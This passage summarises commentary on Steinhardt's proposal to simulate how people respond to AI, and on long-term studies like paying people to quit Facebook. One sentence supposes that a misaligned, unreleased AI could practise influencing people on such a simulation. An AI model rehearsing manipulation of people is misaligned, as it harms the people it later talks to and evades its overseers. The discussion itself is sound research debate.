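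Steinhardt wants researchers to simulate how people respond to AI, so they can test many models quickly. A commenter objects that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also be a good tool for learning how to affect them. Another replies that an unscrupulous company could already experiment on its own users, so simulations would mainly help outside evaluators, who have no users. That answer is convincing for companies, but less so for a misaligned AI that hasn't yet been released and could practise on the simulation.

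Simulations can't show what years of conversation do to a person, so researchers also need long studies with real people. One earlier experiment paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site and then compared them with those who stayed. Researchers could do the same with AI assistants, but a commenter on Steinhardt's post suspects that they have only a short time to recruit people who would agree never to use AI. In a few years, researchers might still be able to pay people to stop, but few of those people would have beliefs that AI had never influenced.
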